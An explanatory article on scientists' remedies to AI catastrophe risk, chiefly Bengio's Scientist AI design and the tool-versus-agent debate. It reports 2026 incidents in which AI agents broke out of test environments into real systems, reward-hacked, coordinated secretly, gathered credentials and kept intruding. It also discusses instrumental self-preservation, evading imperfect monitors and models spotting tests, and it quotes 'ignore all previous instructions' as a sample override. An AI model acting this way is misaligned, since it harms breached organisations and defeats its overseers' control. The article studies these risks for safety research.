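# Build AI differently or stop building it: the two remedies proposed by scientists who fear AI catastrophe

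## What do the scientists agree on, and where do their remedies part?

Researchers who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, have proposed two main ways to prevent it. One is to build AI on different principles so that the danger does not arise, and the other is to stop building the most capable systems. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have each proposed an alternative design. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in California, lead the call to stop.

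All four scientists think that companies could eventually build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and that nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control. They also trace the problem to roughly the same cause. The methods that developers use on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) do not let anyone choose precisely what the finished system will pursue.

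The scientists disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Yudkowsky and Soares regard extinction as the near-certain result of building superintelligence with present methods. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the likelihood unknown and base their case on the precautionary principle that if an experiment could cause extreme harm and nobody can estimate the probability, researchers should assess the risk before running it. They also cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%.

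### How training can produce goals nobody chose

Developers train today's models in two stages, which Bengio describes for lay readers in his September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate what people have written, mostly by predicting how a text continues, over a large fraction of everything ever digitized. The model picks up its knowledge of the world during this stage.

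The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model produces an answer or an action, a person or a program scores it, and the training software adjusts the network slightly to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers apply this to problems with checkable answers, which teaches the model to write out a private "chain of thought" before it replies. They also apply it to tasks that involve software tools and other people, which turns the model into an agent, a system that chooses actions to reach goals. In what they call alignment training, they apply it to the model's general conduct, rewarding whatever human raters approve of or whatever another AI predicts they would approve of.

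The habits that rewards produce during training remain after the rewards stop. Bengio describes the finished system as behaving as if rewards were still coming. He adds that words like "seek" and "try" are shorthand here, as when someone says a plant seeks sunlight. The argument is about what these systems do, so it holds whether or not they have any inner experience.

Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Training an AI to imitate human text can cause misalignment because the writers had goals, and a model that reproduces their patterns also reproduces some of those goals. The wish to survive and to control one's circumstances appears throughout human writing. An AI that learns by imitation could also surpass human abilities. Bengio and colleagues note that many copies of an AI can run at once and exchange information far faster than people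 can, so even ordinary human failings could become dangerous in an AI.

Reward can also go wrong in other ways, most simply by measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions the well-known case of a game-playing agent in a boat race that learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Chatbots learn to flatter for the same reason, since raters often score a pleasing answer above a true one. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to drafting laws without loopholes. It is very hard to list in advance everything one would find unacceptable, and a more capable system is better at finding what the drafters left out.

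Even a perfect reward would not guarantee that an AI learns the intended goal, because more than one goal can fit the same training record. A model rewarded for honest work under inspection may have learned to work honestly or only to pass inspection, and its behavior would look the same either way until the inspections stop. An AI might also seize the reward mechanism itself. Bengio and colleagues cite a mathematical result that, where this is feasible, the best strategy for a system that maximizes reward is to take over the mechanism and then protect itself. The result applies to an ideal maximizer, and no current model fits that description.

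These scientists worry most about what researchers call instrumental goals, which are aims that are useful as steps toward some other goal. Suppose a company gives an AI agent one job, to sell off a warehouse of old stock by the end of the month, and on the 20th the staff decide to switch it off. An agent that picks its actions by their effect on sales will favor any action that keeps it running, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't sell anything once it is off. Getting access to more of the company's accounts would also help with sales, as would hiding a plan that the staff would veto. Self-preservation is the standard example of an instrumental goal because the same reasoning applies to almost any other job.

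This argument is about what a competent goal-seeker would do, but real models are erratic. Bengio replies that larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that serve their goals, so the ideal case indicates where the technology is heading. His reply is an extrapolation, and until 2026 most of the evidence for it came from experiments that researchers had staged.

### The break-ins of 2026

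Between July and September 2026, four AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests of hacking ability that were supposed to stay inside closed environments.

OpenAI's case went furthest. In July its agents got out of their test environment and broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for the answers to the test. Agents that were supposed to work separately also set up an unauthorized message board and used it to divide up the work. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and named four contributing patterns: reward hacking (getting the reward by unintended means), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

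Two of its findings bear on the theory. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so the misconduct was concentrated where honest effort had never worked. Many agents also continued the intrusion for days after they had the answer they needed, because they expected the grading program to check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. This was an evaluation, not a training run, and the extra effort could not raise the agents' scores, which fits fairly well with Bengio's description of behavior that continues after the reward is gone. Models learn scruples as well as ambitions from human text, though, and some agents read the board, wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical, and left.

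Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and eventually found four incidents. In each, a Claude model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) initially judged this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models mistook real targets for part of the exercise. Anthropic revised that judgment in September, after its researchers replayed the most serious case, involving a model named Claude Mythos 5, with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change what the model did; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets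 evidence to justify continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

The remaining two cases resemble Anthropic's. A configuration error also caused Meta's, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and Meta told Fortune (2026) in August that it was still investigating. Google's Gemini gained access to three websites during a test in May. Google said the model had treated the sites as within the scope of the test, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

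In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called the incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. He hypothesizes that they are an expected result of how agents are trained. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, so agents cheat when cheating completes them. Bengio also argues that agents with overlapping goals have an incentive to communicate, so their coordination needs no special cause. If he is right, such behavior could become more severe as models improve, unless developers change their training principles.

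A similar argument appeared in more exact form in December. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that gains reward for accomplishing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Let G be the expected gain from breaking the rule, p the chance of detection, L the penalty, and H the expected reward for staying within the rules. Training favors the violation whenever

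G − pL > H.

Suppose success earns a reward of 10 and an honest attempt succeeds one time in ten, so H, the expected value of honesty, is 1. If breaking the rule guarantees success, the monitor catches one violation in five (p = 0.2) and the penalty is 20, a violation is worth 10 − 4 = 6, and training favors it. A better monitor that catches three in five lowers that value to −2, so training favors obedience. But further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers p again. On a task with no honest solution, H is zero and the incentive to break the rule is strongest.

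Baum argues that under such incentives a model learns to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around, when it should treat them as evidence of what people want. Training can also favor motivated reasoning, even if nobody scores the reasoning, presumably because rewarding an action also strengthens the reasoning that led to it. Alignment training may not fix this, since a model that can tell alignment exercises from real tasks can learn to follow the rules only in the exercises.

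The companies' own data support part of this account. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in its incident, and that the training then reinforced it. Some of its agents also drifted from their assigned tasks and began collecting credentials and access for the benefit of the group. This is about as plain a case of instrumental goals as anyone has recorded outside a staged experiment. But Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not increase during its reinforcement learning, and that adding alignment training reduced it. In a simulated copy of one of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. That looks like progress from ordinary methods, but Anthropic is cautious because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings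 were simulated, which was true in the copy.

Neither company listed self-preservation among the causes. The incidents show that models trained on reward will sometimes cross clear limits to finish a task, and that the developers' testing did not reveal this in advance. That is serious, but narrower than the full theory. Both companies have responded with tighter isolation, more monitoring and more alignment training, and both accept that capabilities may have to advance more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The scientists who fear catastrophe see these as repairs to a method that is itself the problem. Bengio told the United Nations Security Council that month that the companies "offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

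### Build differently, or stop

A design remedy is a proposal to remove the danger by building AI on different principles. Its supporters think the danger lies in how developers build AI, not in intelligence itself. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, argue that a system that only understands the world is intrinsically safer than one that acts on it. A halt is an enforced stop to frontier AI development, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Its supporters think nobody should build superintelligence because nobody can yet build it safely. A halt is the strictest kind of limit, where "limit" means any binding restriction on AI development, from licensing upward.

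Three designs have drawn most of the attention. Bengio's Scientist AI is a system that developers would train to estimate what is true without trying to influence what its answers cause. Russell proposes an assistant that serves a person's preferences but remains uncertain what they are, so it has a reason to ask and to accept correction. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of designs in which a verifier proves that a system meets a safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Yudkowsky and Soares instead demand a halt, which would have to bind every country and company because they think a single superintelligence built anywhere would be enough to kill everyone.

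A person can want both remedies, and several of the scientists who want to build AI differently have signed calls for a prohibition. How much weight to put on each remedy depends on three questions.

A safe design would have to stay safe at superhuman levels of ability and when used by customers who would rather have an agent. If no such design is possible, the only remedy left is to limit the building of AI.

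A sound design for AI might not be ready in time to prevent a catastrophe. Companies keep improving frontier models with the methods they already have, and they could build an uncontrolled superintelligence first.

A minister who hears that a safe version of AI is on the way may see less reason to restrict the dangerous one. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk because a remedy seems available. But the same minister might find a ban on dangerous AI easier to defend if there were a safer kind to permit instead.

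## How would Bengio's Scientist AI work, and what has been proved about it?

Scientist AI is meant to do without imitation of human writing and rewards for results, the two things Bengio blames for unwanted goals. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing it. He and his colleagues proposed the idea in their 2025 paper on superintelligent agents. A larger group has since turned it into a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the conditions such a system would have to meet and proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous one. How useful the bound is depends on premises that are still untested.

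*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's overview for non-specialists by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, breaks agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the range of actions open to a system. They want to make AI as intelligent as possible while restricting the other two. Their model for this is the laws of physics, which give the same prediction for a falling apple no matter who is under the tree.

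### Sorting facts from claims

LawZero would use much the same text that companies use to train language models, but would first convert it in a step called contextualization. Software would mark each record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proved statement. A communication act is a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. Most text, including the theories in scientific papers, would count as communication acts by default.

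This lets a system learn from false statements without accepting them as true. For example, it is true that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ said in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, even though the claim itself is false. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of text saying that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on that text would tend to repeat the claim, whereas a Scientist AI would only learn more about the people who make it.

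The same conversion is supposed to keep out the human goals that language models pick up by imitation. If someone writes that they are afraid to die, a Scientist AI would treat the sentence as evidence about the writer. It would also treat a planted command such as "ignore all previous instructions" as evidence that someone wrote those words, so the designers expect it to resist some of the tricks that work on chatbots.

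### Estimating what is true

The core of the system is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might return 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but of the next word, so it can give a false sentence a high probability if people are likely to write it.

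The training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a statement deserves once all the evidence is in. In symbols,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where y is the statement, x is the context, Dₙ is the dataset of n records, and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. The authors want a broad prior that favors simpler causal explanations.

Suppose a manufacturer advertises that its pill shortens colds, and the prior probability that the pill works is 10%. The company would run the advertisement with probability 0.9 if the pill works and 0.8 if it doesn't, so Bayes' rule raises the probability that it works only to about 11%. Then an independent trial reports a benefit, which it would do with probability 0.8 if the pill works and 0.05 if it doesn't. This raises the probability to about 67%. The trial is much better evidence than the advertisement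 because it would rarely report a benefit if the pill didn't work. A system can reason this way only if its data identify the source of each claim.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor "honest" if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kinds of explanation it can represent, and not on the effects those answers will have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. No one can compute the exact posterior for a dataset this large, so the network would have to approximate it, and the paper lists how to do this efficiently as an open problem.

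A second component, the Explainer, helps with harder questions. It proposes hypotheses that might bear on the answer, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. For example, to estimate whether a drug prevents strokes, the Explainer might propose that the drug lowers blood pressure. Suppose the Predictor gives that hypothesis a probability of 80%, and gives the drug a 70% chance of preventing strokes if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The combined estimate is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58%. The system would repeat this over several sets of hypotheses and average the results, and users could read the hypotheses as an explanation.

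During training, whenever a record says that someone claimed x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among the hypotheses that might explain the record. If a company claims that its pill works, for example, the pill may work or the company may just want to sell it, and the Predictor has to assign a probability to each possibility. This gives the network practice at judging truth in subjects such as politics or history, where verified facts are scarce.

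Fornasiere and colleagues say that only the part that estimates probabilities has to be neutral, since it can reject misleading arguments from the part that generates arguments. This holds if the estimates are perfectly consistent with one another, because then the choice of hypotheses can't change the final answer. A real network's estimates will be somewhat inconsistent, so a slanted choice of hypotheses could change the answer.

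### Deciding whether to answer

Having no goals would also not stop the Predictor from helping a poisoner. The designers therefore put a guardrail between the Predictor and the user. They describe a harmful event in words, and ordinary software has the Predictor estimate how likely that event is if the system gives its answer and if it gives none.

In LawZero's example, a user enters the statement that steps X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that this is true. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing that estimate would cause a harm on the designers' list. That risk is much too high, so the user gets no prediction.

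The rule in the 2026 paper compares log-odds. If p₁ is the probability of harm with the answer and p₀ the probability without it, the system withholds the answer whenever

log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. LawZero gives no figure for p₀ in the toxin case. If it were 1%, the left side would be about 3.7, meaning that the answer multiplies the odds of harm by 42, and any cautious threshold would block it. But if the harm had a 29% chance of happening anyway, the left side would be only 0.05, and the system might well answer. The guardrail limits the harm that an answer adds, and puts no ceiling on the total. Log-odds do make it sensitive to rare disasters: a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts about as much as a rise from 1% to 9%.

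Small increases in risk can also add up. If each of a thousand answers raised the odds of a catastrophe by 1% and the effects accumulated, the odds would end up about 21,000 times higher, even though each answer had passed the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for a whole deployment and say that designers must check or assume that the guardrail keeps the deployment within it. They also assume that giving no answer is safe, which might not hold when a doctor asks about an overdose.

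A more basic weakness of the guardrail is that the Predictor is used to check its own answers. If it consistently underestimated one kind of harm, the guardrail would let through the answers it is meant to block. Most of the paper is about whether training could produce a Predictor with this kind of bias.

### Removing the reward for influence

A forecaster can be right by understanding the world or by changing it. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and throws the match. A Predictor rewarded in training for the accuracy of its published forecasts could also learn to make them come true, on a larger scale.

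Consequence-invariance is meant to remove that incentive. The training process may score a Predictor only against a fixed dataset. Engineers may not train it on outcomes that its own answers caused, reward it for effects that it merely predicts, or choose among saved versions of the network by how their forecasts fared after release. Observations made after release can enter the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records. The rule applies to the organization as well as the software, because a company that kept the versions its customers liked would also be selecting for consequences.

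The Predictor must still forecast the effects of its own answers for the guardrail to work. Training therefore includes questions such as "If the system were to answer q, how likely would event Y be?" The answer q is fixed from outside, and the outcome does not influence how the network chooses its answers. Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions "remains an open problem".

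Sometimes several conflicting forecasts would each come true if published. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail might cause a run that ruins it, while a forecast that it will survive might prevent the run. The design leaves the choice between such forecasts to the surrounding software, which must use explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm.

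In the paper's simpler example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line. Before each move, a Predictor publishes a probability that the marker will go right. Any number it publishes between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability, so every answer in that range is accurate. The Predictor could answer 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and they would drive the marker to +10 and keep it nearby.

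Rewarding accuracy can't exclude this Predictor, but the formal version of consequence-invariance can. It requires a Predictor to treat two futures alike if they were equally likely beforehand and differ only by a relabeling. Left and right are mirror images here. If b(z) is the amount by which the answer at position z exceeds 1/2, the requirement is

b(−z) = −b(z).

A push to the right at +5 must come with an equal push to the left at −5. The Predictor that steers toward +10 pushes right at both places, so it breaks the rule.

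The authors state two gaps in the rule. First, a Predictor that pushes the marker toward 0 from both sides satisfies the rule, because 0 is its own mirror image. Second, the protection depends on how many symmetries a situation has and whether the system's language can express them. The authors call this a critical caveat but do not analyze it. Random noise always supplies some symmetries, but a future in which engineers give an AI more computing power has no obvious mirror image. The rule also does not constrain outcomes that the past already settles.

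The paper proves that the ideal posterior satisfies the rule. A half-trained network almost certainly won't, because ordinary errors are lopsided, so the paper applies the rule to the training process instead. It acknowledges that this is difficult to check from a system's behavior.

### The bound

Training that never rewards influence might still produce a harmful Predictor by accident, and the paper's main theorem limits the chance of this. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail on would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above the deployment limit, compared with never answering anything. The paper calculates that increase using the ideal posterior, so a hazard that the data give no reason to suspect does not count.

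Every Predictor has a loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the posterior's. Sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands of similar loss. Before training, when the network's settings are random, some fraction of the Predictors in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction in any band. The theorem holds at every step of training:

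probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were one thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion instead, the bound would be 1 and would rule out nothing. These figures are invented. Nobody has measured either quantity, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice.

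The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times the fraction before training, which is at most R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average across the bands, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell. The hard part is showing that this product is small.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compares this to the game of Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn and a game takes a hundred moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. The paper applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments each, the Predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 situations in the dangerous direction. If 1% of Predictors made any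 one of these errors and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument, which treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each possible query. If arrows of a given length point in all directions equally often, almost none of them line up with a small set of dangerous directions. With a million dimensions, 10,000 of them dangerous, the average arrow has 1% of its squared length in the dangerous dimensions. If an arrow needed at least 5% to be dangerous, the paper's formula puts the fraction of dangerous arrows below one in 10⁸⁹⁰⁰.

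Neural networks don't make errors evenly in all directions, though. One badly learned concept, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce all 10,000 of the chatbot guardrail's errors. The probability of making them all would then be the probability of learning that one bad concept. The paper acknowledges in general terms that the estimate can collapse if dangerous errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalizes. It argues that training would penalize a distorted concept because it would clash with so much other evidence. That seems plausible for crude distortions but less so for subtle ones.

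Rarity also offers no protection against something that training searches for. Programs that win at Go are as rare among random programs as Bengio's calculation implies, yet developers have built them because training rewarded winning. So the argument works only if C_bad is small as well, and consequence-invariance is meant to keep it small. With no reward for consequences, training could favor dangerous Predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something training does respond to. The authors argue, but have not proved, that any such correlation should be weak.

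### Proofs, assumptions and a missing algorithm

| Step in the argument | Status | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved | Read the proof |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given the definition of C_bad | Read the proof |
| With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior | Assumed | Test its calibration on questions with known answers |
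| Factual statements keep their ordinary meaning in subjects with few verified facts | Assumed | Compare answers across paraphrases, translations and contradictions |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued informally | Search for them; finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it |
| Training does not favor dangerous Predictors | Argued informally | Test whether signals used in training can pick out dangerous Predictors of equal loss |
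| The ideal posterior, behind the guardrail, is safe over a whole deployment | Assumed | Analyze each kind of harm and each deployment separately |

The proved results are sound but modest. The paper proves that confident errors become vanishingly rare with more training, but this follows almost directly from the assumption that the Predictor approaches the posterior. Measuring R_shell directly looks infeasible for the bands that matter most, because a useful Predictor would have a very low loss, and drawing random networks until one was that good would take impractically long.

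A simpler result does not depend on the argument about C_bad. If the Predictor eventually matches the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the finished system is safe too. But this holds only in the limit of unlimited computing power, which real systems don't reach.

Contextualization, the step that sorts data into facts and claims, is the largest gap in the engineering. Bengio and colleagues specify what this step must achieve but give no completed algorithm for it. Their examples suggest that facts and claims will be hard to separate. They list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, yet they also say that scientific theories, as communicated, should count as claims. Recording a fact as a claim only wastes evidence, but recording a falsehood as a fact gives it a probability of 1 in the posterior, which no later evidence can correct. They expect such errors to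 be rare and propose checks on data quality and more abstention where the data look doubtful.

The posterior must also be able to represent the truth. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an essay on an earlier theorem by Bengio and colleagues, objects that the theorem holds only if the system considers a correct theory of the world, and argues that verifying this would amount to having solved the safety problem. The 2026 paper makes the same assumption for its accuracy argument, on the grounds that natural language, mathematics and computer code can together express every known scientific theory. The new bound holds without the assumption because it measures danger using the posterior's own probabilities, but it is worth much less if the posterior is mistaken.

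### Getting the Predictor to report what it has learned

In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues posed a problem that bears on every design of this kind. The problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge, is how to make sure that a model's answers reflect what it has learned when people can't check those answers. A model trained on auditors' reports, for example, might learn to answer the question "Did this firm commit fraud?" with what an auditor would conclude rather than what the model itself has learned. The two answers agree on almost all the training data but differ when the fraud is good enough to fool auditors.

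Scientist AI is supposed to use syntax to distinguish what someone would say from what is true. A user can ask what an auditor would say or ask whether fraud took place, and training gives the network practice with both forms. Bengio and his coauthors also appeal to simplicity. The hypothesis that the firm committed fraud helps explain bank records, emails and court rulings as well as the audit. A hidden alternative meaning would have to explain all of that equally well, and would usually be more complicated.

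Bengio claims a partial solution in which, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor's confident answers would be trustworthy, though it might still fail to reveal something it has worked out. This would be enough for a guardrail, because the system can refuse any action that the Predictor isn't confident is safe. When asked at the same talk which part of the program might prove hardest, he said that the meaning of these hypotheses might drift during training. He had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested testing for it by comparing how the Predictor and a normal language model use words.

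The 2026 paper acknowledges that the problem is not fully solved. A network might contain information that it can't express in words, or a hidden process that gives sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. The paper relies on the claim that such coordinated distortions are rare and that training doesn't favor them. If that claim is wrong, safety would depend more on R_shell and C_bad, the two quantities that nobody can measure.

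### Learning causes without experiments

Critics also object that a system can't learn what causes what by reading. People who take vitamins may be healthier on average, either because vitamins help or because health-conscious people buy them. An experiment that assigns vitamins at random can show which explanation is right, but more records of the same kind can't. Scientist AI needs causal knowledge more than most systems do, because its guardrail has to estimate what an answer would cause.

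The paper has no direct reply to this. It assumes that a growing dataset reveals everything about the world's causal structure that observation could reveal, and critics dispute much of that assumption. Still, several features of the design help. The data would include the results of past experiments, such as medical trials, and the causal models would not be allowed to place an effect before its cause. Bengio describes the system as a theoretical scientist who studies experimental data and leaves the experiments to others. People or separate software could use its predictions to plan new experiments and add the results to a later dataset.

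So it is possible to learn causes without acting, as students do whenever they read about a trial. The objection that learning causes requires acting has more force where nobody has run the relevant experiment. An honest Predictor would then have to remain uncertain, and a rival system that could run its own experiments would learn faster. This largely applies to the effects of a new and very capable AI on the world.

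### The evidence so far

No experiments on Scientist AI appear to have been published as of December 2026. The 2026 paper reports none, and LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), mentions only experiments the team proposes. The announcement also says the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper supports a weaker claim, that the same training constraints should serve both, and says competitive performance depends on separate premises.

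LawZero's *Research* page lists one experimental study, which tested existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by blanking out part of the activity or by adding random noise, and then asked the model to identify the sentence. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, all did so easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use the blanking technique during training, so a model might tell from it that training is under way. The result adds to the worry that models behave differently when they detect a test, but it doesn't show whether Scientist AI would work.

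In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Bengio said that the coming year or two would require a lot of engineering. He said LawZero could reuse most of the data and techniques behind current models, and would mainly need to change the training objective and the format of the data. He also said the mathematics is meant to guarantee that the AI won't do harm "of its own accord". The guarantee does not cover people who use the system to do harm, or agents that someone builds from the Predictor.

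LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article published by Be Giant in November. The quickest prototype would be an existing language model retrained on contextualized data. Bengio and colleagues think this prototype could show whether their method improves safety and reasoning, but the system in their safety argument does not start from a pretrained language model. A successful prototype would be encouraging but would not test the theorem's main premises.

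## Does an AI without goals stay that way once people use it?

The Predictor in Bengio's design only answers questions, but a customer could connect its answers to software that acts on them. Researchers argued about this possibility well before today's language models. They used "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions and "tool" for one that shows its results and leaves the decision to a person.

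### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for building AI as a tool in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was explaining why it would not recommend the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The program has no goal that misleading the driver would serve, and a driver who dislikes the route can ask for another.

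Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would best serve some goal, given a fixed set of data. A tool then shows the user that action and its likely effects, whereas an agent carries it out. He argued that programmers can leave out the instruction to act wherever they can separate the two steps. A tool that needs more data can recommend how to collect it.

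So an AI can make plans without having the power to act on them. But by Karnofsky's description, turning a tool into an agent takes little work, since anyone who has the planning step can add an instruction to act. He considered the objection that people racing for power would do this, and answered that the right protection was security measures to stop them. Those measures restrict people, which an AI's design can't do by itself.

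Yudkowsky replied the same year that problems arise before anyone acts on the program's answers. No program can check every possible plan for curing a disease, so a general planner has to search, and what it finds depends on how it searches. Users often couldn't check the result. If the program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can tell by looking whether the protein will fold as predicted. Designers might then have the program favor explanations that leave users well informed or better off, but it would then be choosing its words for their effect on people. In an example from the online discussion, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die of it, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease without any spending on treatment.

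Consequence-invariance resolves this objection for the Predictor itself, because training never scores an answer by its effect on the listener. The objection still applies to software that submits many plans to the Predictor and shows the user the best one, because that software chooses plans by their effects. Yudkowsky granted that a planning oracle might be the best approach, but thought making one safe would take much the same expertise as making a safe agent.

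In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he once assumed AI experts had strong reasons not to worry about the risks, and that he thought the tool-agent distinction was a good candidate for one. He dropped the assumption as he got to know the field.

### Why tools turn into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will beat tools on both economic value and intelligence. Unlike a tool, an agent can act without waiting for a person to approve each action, and it can learn from what it does. A reader commenting on Wiblin's summary of his interview with Bengio similarly argued that an army whose superintelligent system aims and fires by itself has an obvious advantage over one whose system only advises soldiers where to aim.

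The economic half of this argument has held up well. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book, that companies are trying to build agents because users want them. The half about intelligence is less settled, since today's models still get much of their knowledge from pretraining.

A tool might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post, describes asking a tool for the best plan that uses only its owner's resources. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge. This could happen even if the tool had no ambition, as long as its owner took the advice.

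In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) looked for safe ways to use a powerful predictor. They consider prediction the easiest objective to get a model to adopt because it is so simple. But they warn against planning with a system that predicts only what cameras and other sensors will record. If its owner always picked the action predicted to lead to the largest number of happy people, that action might only make people look happy on camera. Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this by answering questions about facts as well as observations, but this works only if its answers reflect what it has learned.

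Hubinger and his coauthors suggest asking for conditional predictions instead. For example, a user could tell the model that a capable researcher has started a project and ask what the results will look like in a year. The risk is that the model predicts a hostile AI will write up those results. An accurate prediction would then reproduce what the hostile AI would write, even though the predictor has no goals. Scientist AI is less exposed to this because it returns probabilities, but someone could still use those probabilities to assemble a plan. Hubinger and his coauthors think careful conditioning is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from such models, but those abilities are well short of superintelligence.

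### From predictor to agent

Bengio's emphasis has changed. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he mainly proposed non-agentic AI as a guardrail to monitor other companies' agents, though he mentioned that it might lead to safe agents later. In the April 2026 interview, published by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, he said he could have explained the idea better, because the world is demanding agents and people reasonably ask how a pure predictor helps. He now describes an agentic Scientist AI as the next step after the guardrail.

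The conversion is simple in outline. Software lists the actions available in a situation and asks the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal safely. It then takes the action a with the highest value of

P(goal achieved and no harm | situation, do a).

Repeating this at every step produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The system's goals would come from the questions, where people could read them.

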